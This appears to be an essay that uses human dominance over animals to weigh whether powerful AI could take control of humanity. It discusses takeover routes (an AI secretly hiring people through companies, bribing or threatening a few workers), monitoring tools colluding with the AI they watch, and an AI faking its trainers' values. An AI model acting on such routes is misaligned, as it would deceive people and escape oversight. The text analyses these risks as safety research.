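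Lee points out that robots have clumsy hands and wear out quickly. The delivery robots he saw six years ago worked well but still aren't everywhere. Many people who run chip factories also have knowledge that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that poor brains limit robots more than poor bodies do, and that companies will train AI on this unwritten knowledge because it is valuable. Lee's examples are good evidence that robots have spread slowly, but they are weaker evidence about a world with far more capable AI, because they come from years when AI could do little to design or operate robots.

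An AI's dependence on people would not by itself give them control over it. Humans depend on cattle and honeybees and dominate both. The weaker side gains power only if it can withhold what the other side needs, which cattle cannot choose to do. People could go on strike, but very large numbers of them would have to act together, and they might not know that they were working for a hostile AI, since an AI with money could hire them through ordinary companies.

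For now, AI's dependence on people gives it a strong reason to keep them alive, but a much weaker reason to leave them in charge. Cotra thinks AI could take over the world and stay in control while still relying on people for physical work. Lee can imagine an AI running a society by giving instructions to people with cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he doubts people would put up with it. Rodriguez describes an interview in which the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that superintelligent systems might coach unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. If AI came to need only a few hundred or thousand people, it could rely on those it had bribed, threatened or persuaded.

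### AI on the human side

People can also use some AI systems to counter others. Rangers protect gorillas from poachers, which is slightly similar, but the gorillas did not recruit the rangers and cannot direct them.

Grace argues in the 2022 essay on AI risk that a system without goals of its own could do almost the same mental work as one with goals, as long as a person decided what to ask of it. If so, people with such tools might remain nearly as capable as any independent AI. Companies can save labour by letting AI make the strategic decisions too. But employers often prefer workers who reliably follow rules to those who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, and they may want the same from AI.

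This difference reduces the chance of AI dominance if the AI tools reliably serve human interests and are nearly as capable as the systems they guard against. Neither condition is certain. If developers train the tools with the same imperfect methods as those systems, the tools may have the same faults, and they may also cooperate with the AI they are supposed to watch.

### Values learned from people

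AI might also pick up human values from the writing it learns from. Grace compares this to learning what faces look like. AI trained on photographs almost always gives faces noses, although nobody wrote a rule about them. A person who tries to write down everything people care about may leave out something important, just as a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose. The AI's values also don't have to match human values perfectly, since people's values differ from one another's.

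Grace makes an important exception for an AI that understands its situation, which might pretend to have the values its trainers wanted while its real goals could be almost anything. Carlsmith similarly warns that AI systems will wear "human costumes", because developers train them to seem human and they may have their own reasons to keep up the appearance. An AI's understanding of people is therefore poor evidence that it cares about them.

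Even an AI with human values might treat people badly. Chimpanzees share much of their emotional make-up with people through common ancestry, and this has not protected them. An AI that treated weaker species as people usually have would be a bad ruler for humans. Shared values could prevent dominance if they included a wish to leave people in charge. Otherwise they would affect only how the AI used its power.

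### What happened to dominated animals

The many large animals under human power have had very different fates. The moa died out, though probably nobody intended it. Chimpanzees lost much of their forest to people who wanted the land. Aurochs, the wild ancestors of cattle, died out in Poland in 1627, but there are now about 1.5 billion cattle.

Domestication shows that a species can thrive in numbers without its members living well. Chickens are among the most numerous birds in history, but people kill more than 70 billion of them a year, and most of those raised for meat live only about six weeks. Dogs also far outnumber their wild relatives, and many live in comfort, but people still decide whether they may breed.

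Some gorillas have done better than the gorilla problem suggests. The mountain gorilla population in the Virunga mountains of central Africa grew from about 250 in 1981 to 604 in 2016. Rangers remove snares, vets treat injured animals, and in Rwanda tourists pay $1,500 to spend an hour with them. The gorillas benefit because people will pay to see them, although they never bargained for this protection. Some humans poach gorillas while others protect them, which suggests that powerful AI systems might also disagree about what to do with people.

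A stronger side can sometimes protect a weaker one while giving up very little. The Earth receives less than a two-billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky calculates that, for an AI that captured all the rest, leaving this light to humanity would mean giving up about the same share of its resources as $77 is of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. He adds that Arnault won't hand over $77 just because he can afford it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that AI will spare the Earth simply because space is large. But because the share is so small, a superintelligence might need to care about people only a little to leave them a great deal. Human conduct is mixed evidence on this point, since people have saved some species with little effort and let others disappear that would have been just as easy to save.

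### Gentleness and its limits

Two documentaries that Carlsmith discusses show how much the weaker side's safety depends on the stronger side's attitude. In *My Octopus Teacher*, the filmmaker Craig Foster visits a wild octopus every day and approaches it so gently that it begins to ride on his hand. In *Grizzly Man*, Timothy Treadwell spends thirteen summers among Alaskan bears, which he loves, and refuses to put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003, a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend, despite his gentleness toward the bears.

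Carlsmith argues that people should try to be both kind and careful towards AI, because some systems, including some dangerous ones, may be conscious and deserve moral concern. That seems right, though kindness can replace control only if it makes the AI kind in return.

A powerful AI that sincerely tried to serve people might still do it badly. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* imagines ants that have somehow made humans serve them. In one story, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they cannot help when an infection destroys the colonies. In another, the humans enjoy killing anteaters so much that they set up vast anteater farms, which the ants cannot understand, and release the animals next to ant colonies.

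Safeguards create their own problems. If humans may only give ants information, they cannot explain infection to them. If humans may only take actions that ants would recognise, they can lead a sick ant away from its nest but cannot use an antifungal drug. Without that restriction, a council of humans debates whether ants would want to travel in spaceships if ants could understand what spaceships are. The humans mean well, but by then they are largely deciding what is good for ants.

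Vinding argues that comparing people to ants may be too pessimistic, because people can reason about minds more capable than their own. Conitzer doubts that human understanding extends to everything important, and points out that physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. But a patient can agree to take an antifungal drug after a short explanation, without knowing the chemistry. People could direct a well-meaning AI in a similar way, as long as it could explain how its plans would affect them.
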